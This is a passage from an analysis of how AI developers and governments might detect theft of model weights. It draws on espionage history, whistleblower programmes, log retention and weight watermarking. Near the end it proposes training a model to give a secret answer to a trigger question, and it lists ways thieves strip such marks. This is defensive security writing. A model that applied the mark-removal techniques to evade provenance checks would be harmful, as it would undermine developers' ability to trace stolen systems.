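The victim made the other discovery on its own. On about 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company worked out that it had been there for about two days, and security cameras had recorded one of its engineers near the room on several dates. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording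 Device at OpenAI* (2026). These are allegations in a criminal complaint, and the charge is intercepting conversations, not stealing weights.

Two days is extremely fast compared with the historical cases. But the recorder was a physical object behind a television, in a room that people used and cameras covered, and copying weights leaves no such object to find. The case shows that a developer's own staff can catch a careless intruder quickly, much as the FBI caught would-be spies who telephoned the Soviet embassy.

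### Proposals for human sources

Most recent ideas for using human sources in AI come from research on verifying international agreements, usually to find out whether a country is secretly developing AI it has promised not to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, and rates them as feasible within a year. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against secret projects.

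Some of these ideas would also help uncover a theft. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could enforce agreed rules, proposes that intelligence agencies try to penetrate other countries' intelligence services and militaries. The study addresses attempts to get around the chips' controls, but the same services would probably commission, receive or assess stolen weights. In the historical record, the best evidence came from inside such services.

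Rewards for whistleblowers could also work, with some changes. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A foreign intelligence service that stole weights would probably never pay a fine, so governments would have to offer a fixed sum instead of a share of the penalties. Scher's suggestion of asylum for a whistleblower's family fits the record better, since Mitrokhin and Jerzy Korycinski both brought their families with them.

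A potential source also needs a safe way to make contact. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state could physically or digitally stop employees from reaching the authorities, so they suggest regular in-person interviews. An international agreement might give inspectors the right to hold these interviews. Without one, a government that had stolen weights would have no reason to let foreigners question its engineers. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but this would discourage researchers from revealing that country's theft.

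Scher and colleagues add that people inside a secret AI project might talk because they themselves fear the danger it poses. That fear could be a strong motive for researchers building something more powerful than any existing system, but it would probably be weaker for a technician running a copy of a model that millions of people already used.

Other proposals would do little to detect a theft. Agencies could watch foreign AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour, such as leaving a public job for a secret one, but running a stolen model might require only a handful of people. Agencies could also search for hidden data centres using satellites or power records. These might reveal a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draws about 130 megawatts, but a stolen model could run on far fewer chips or in a known data centre.

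A search can miss even large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 20.2 million AI chips have been produced and that researchers can trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The study recommends whistleblower programmes partly because some sites could still be hidden. But finding every chip would not reveal a theft unless inspectors could also tell which model the chips were running.

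Scher also proposes testing AI models for unexplained gains in capability. This could expose a stolen model if the thief released it as their own. Such a gain could also come from distillation or a real advance, so the test would at most justify an investigation. It also can't work on a model that nobody outside the project can use.

Gekker and colleagues deal with theft more directly. They write that there are no clear procedures for detecting and attributing model theft, and recommend that governments share classified intelligence about threats with AI developers. They also propose standing channels between developers and agencies, stricter vetting of staff, and exercises that simulate a theft. The W-88 investigation went wrong at the stage of getting a source's information to someone who could use it. These measures would make that step more likely to succeed, though they would not recruit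 a source in a foreign service.

They expect attribution to be easier than public proof, because the US government usually identifies who carried out a major cyber operation. That is consistent with Venona, which led the FBI to Theodore Hall but gave prosecutors nothing they would use in court. But a government can attribute only the thefts it knows about, so its success rate doesn't indicate how many it has missed.

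Some caution about the agenda is reasonable because several contributors work for companies that sell the kind of security services it recommends, which it discloses, and only 14 people took part in the workshop that ranked the priorities. But the case for sharing intelligence doesn't depend on their votes, because governments often learned of past thefts from sources that no private company could have had.

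### What developers can prepare

A developer can't recruit a mole in a foreign intelligence service, but it can prepare to use a tip from one. The first step is to agree on contacts with the relevant agencies in advance. Each side needs named people, substitutes, and a way to confirm a call is genuine. The Democratic National Committee had none of these when an FBI agent telephoned, and its technician doubted the caller was really from the FBI.

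At least one of the developer's contacts should have a security clearance. Gekker and colleagues point out that companies without suitable vetting can't receive classified intelligence about threats. Agencies may be free to send a version without the secret details, but sometimes the company needs those details. Investigators can do very little with a warning that a foreign service has one of the company's models, but a date, a file name or the size of the copy could narrow the search to a few computers.

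The two sides should also agree on who decides what happens to a suspect. The FBI wanted Wen Ho Lee to keep his access so as not to alert him, then failed to watch him. A developer could face the same choice about an engineer with access to its newest model. Leaving that engineer in place makes sense only if someone has agreed to monitor everything they do.

Developers should keep their logs for years. The BRICKSTORM investigations found that many companies keep them for only 90 days. If the mean exposure lag were eight years, only 3% of thefts would come to light within 90 days, 46% within five years and 71% within ten. If the mean were two years, 12% would come to light within 90 days and 92% within five years. These figures come from the same simple formula and are equally rough, but keeping logs for longer helps a lot in both cases.

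The most useful logs would record who opened or copied the weights, how much data left the network and who entered the computer rooms. Storing all network traffic would be expensive, but a summary of large transfers takes up little space. Developers should keep a copy of these logs where neither an intruder nor an administrator can alter it. They should also limit who can read the logs, since years of records about employees are sensitive.

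The logs need to cover everyone with access, including contractors and cloud providers. Gaps in travel records made it harder for the W-88 investigators to look beyond Los Alamos. Incomplete logs could mislead a developer in the same way, by making the best-documented office look like the most likely source of the leak.

Distinctive names would help a source describe the files he had seen. A developer could give each stored copy of a model its own unusual file name or internal code name and record where it kept that copy. A technician might remember an odd name even if he knew nothing about AI. The dates and places on many of Vetrov's documents helped investigators in a similar way.

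The developer could also make tiny changes to the weights, different in each copy and too small to affect the model's answers. A source could then prove which copy had been stolen without smuggling out a terabyte of data. He could just report the file's hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file's contents. If the hash matched one on the developer's list, it would be very strong evidence that the weights were stolen from a particular place.

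A thief can defeat some of these marks. Renaming a file removes the original name, and changing a single weight changes the file's hash. Further training, or rounding the weights to save memory, may also erase the smaller changes. Several kinds of mark are therefore better than one, and few employees should know what they are. A developer could also train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, which a source with access to the running model could ask. That answer might survive changes that altered every file.

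A genuine mark would not prove that the source could be trusted. The W-88 document contained real American secrets, even though the CIA came to believe that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in who supplied it. A matching hash would show that someone had the developer's file, but investigators would still have to find out who took it, what else was missing and why the source came forward.
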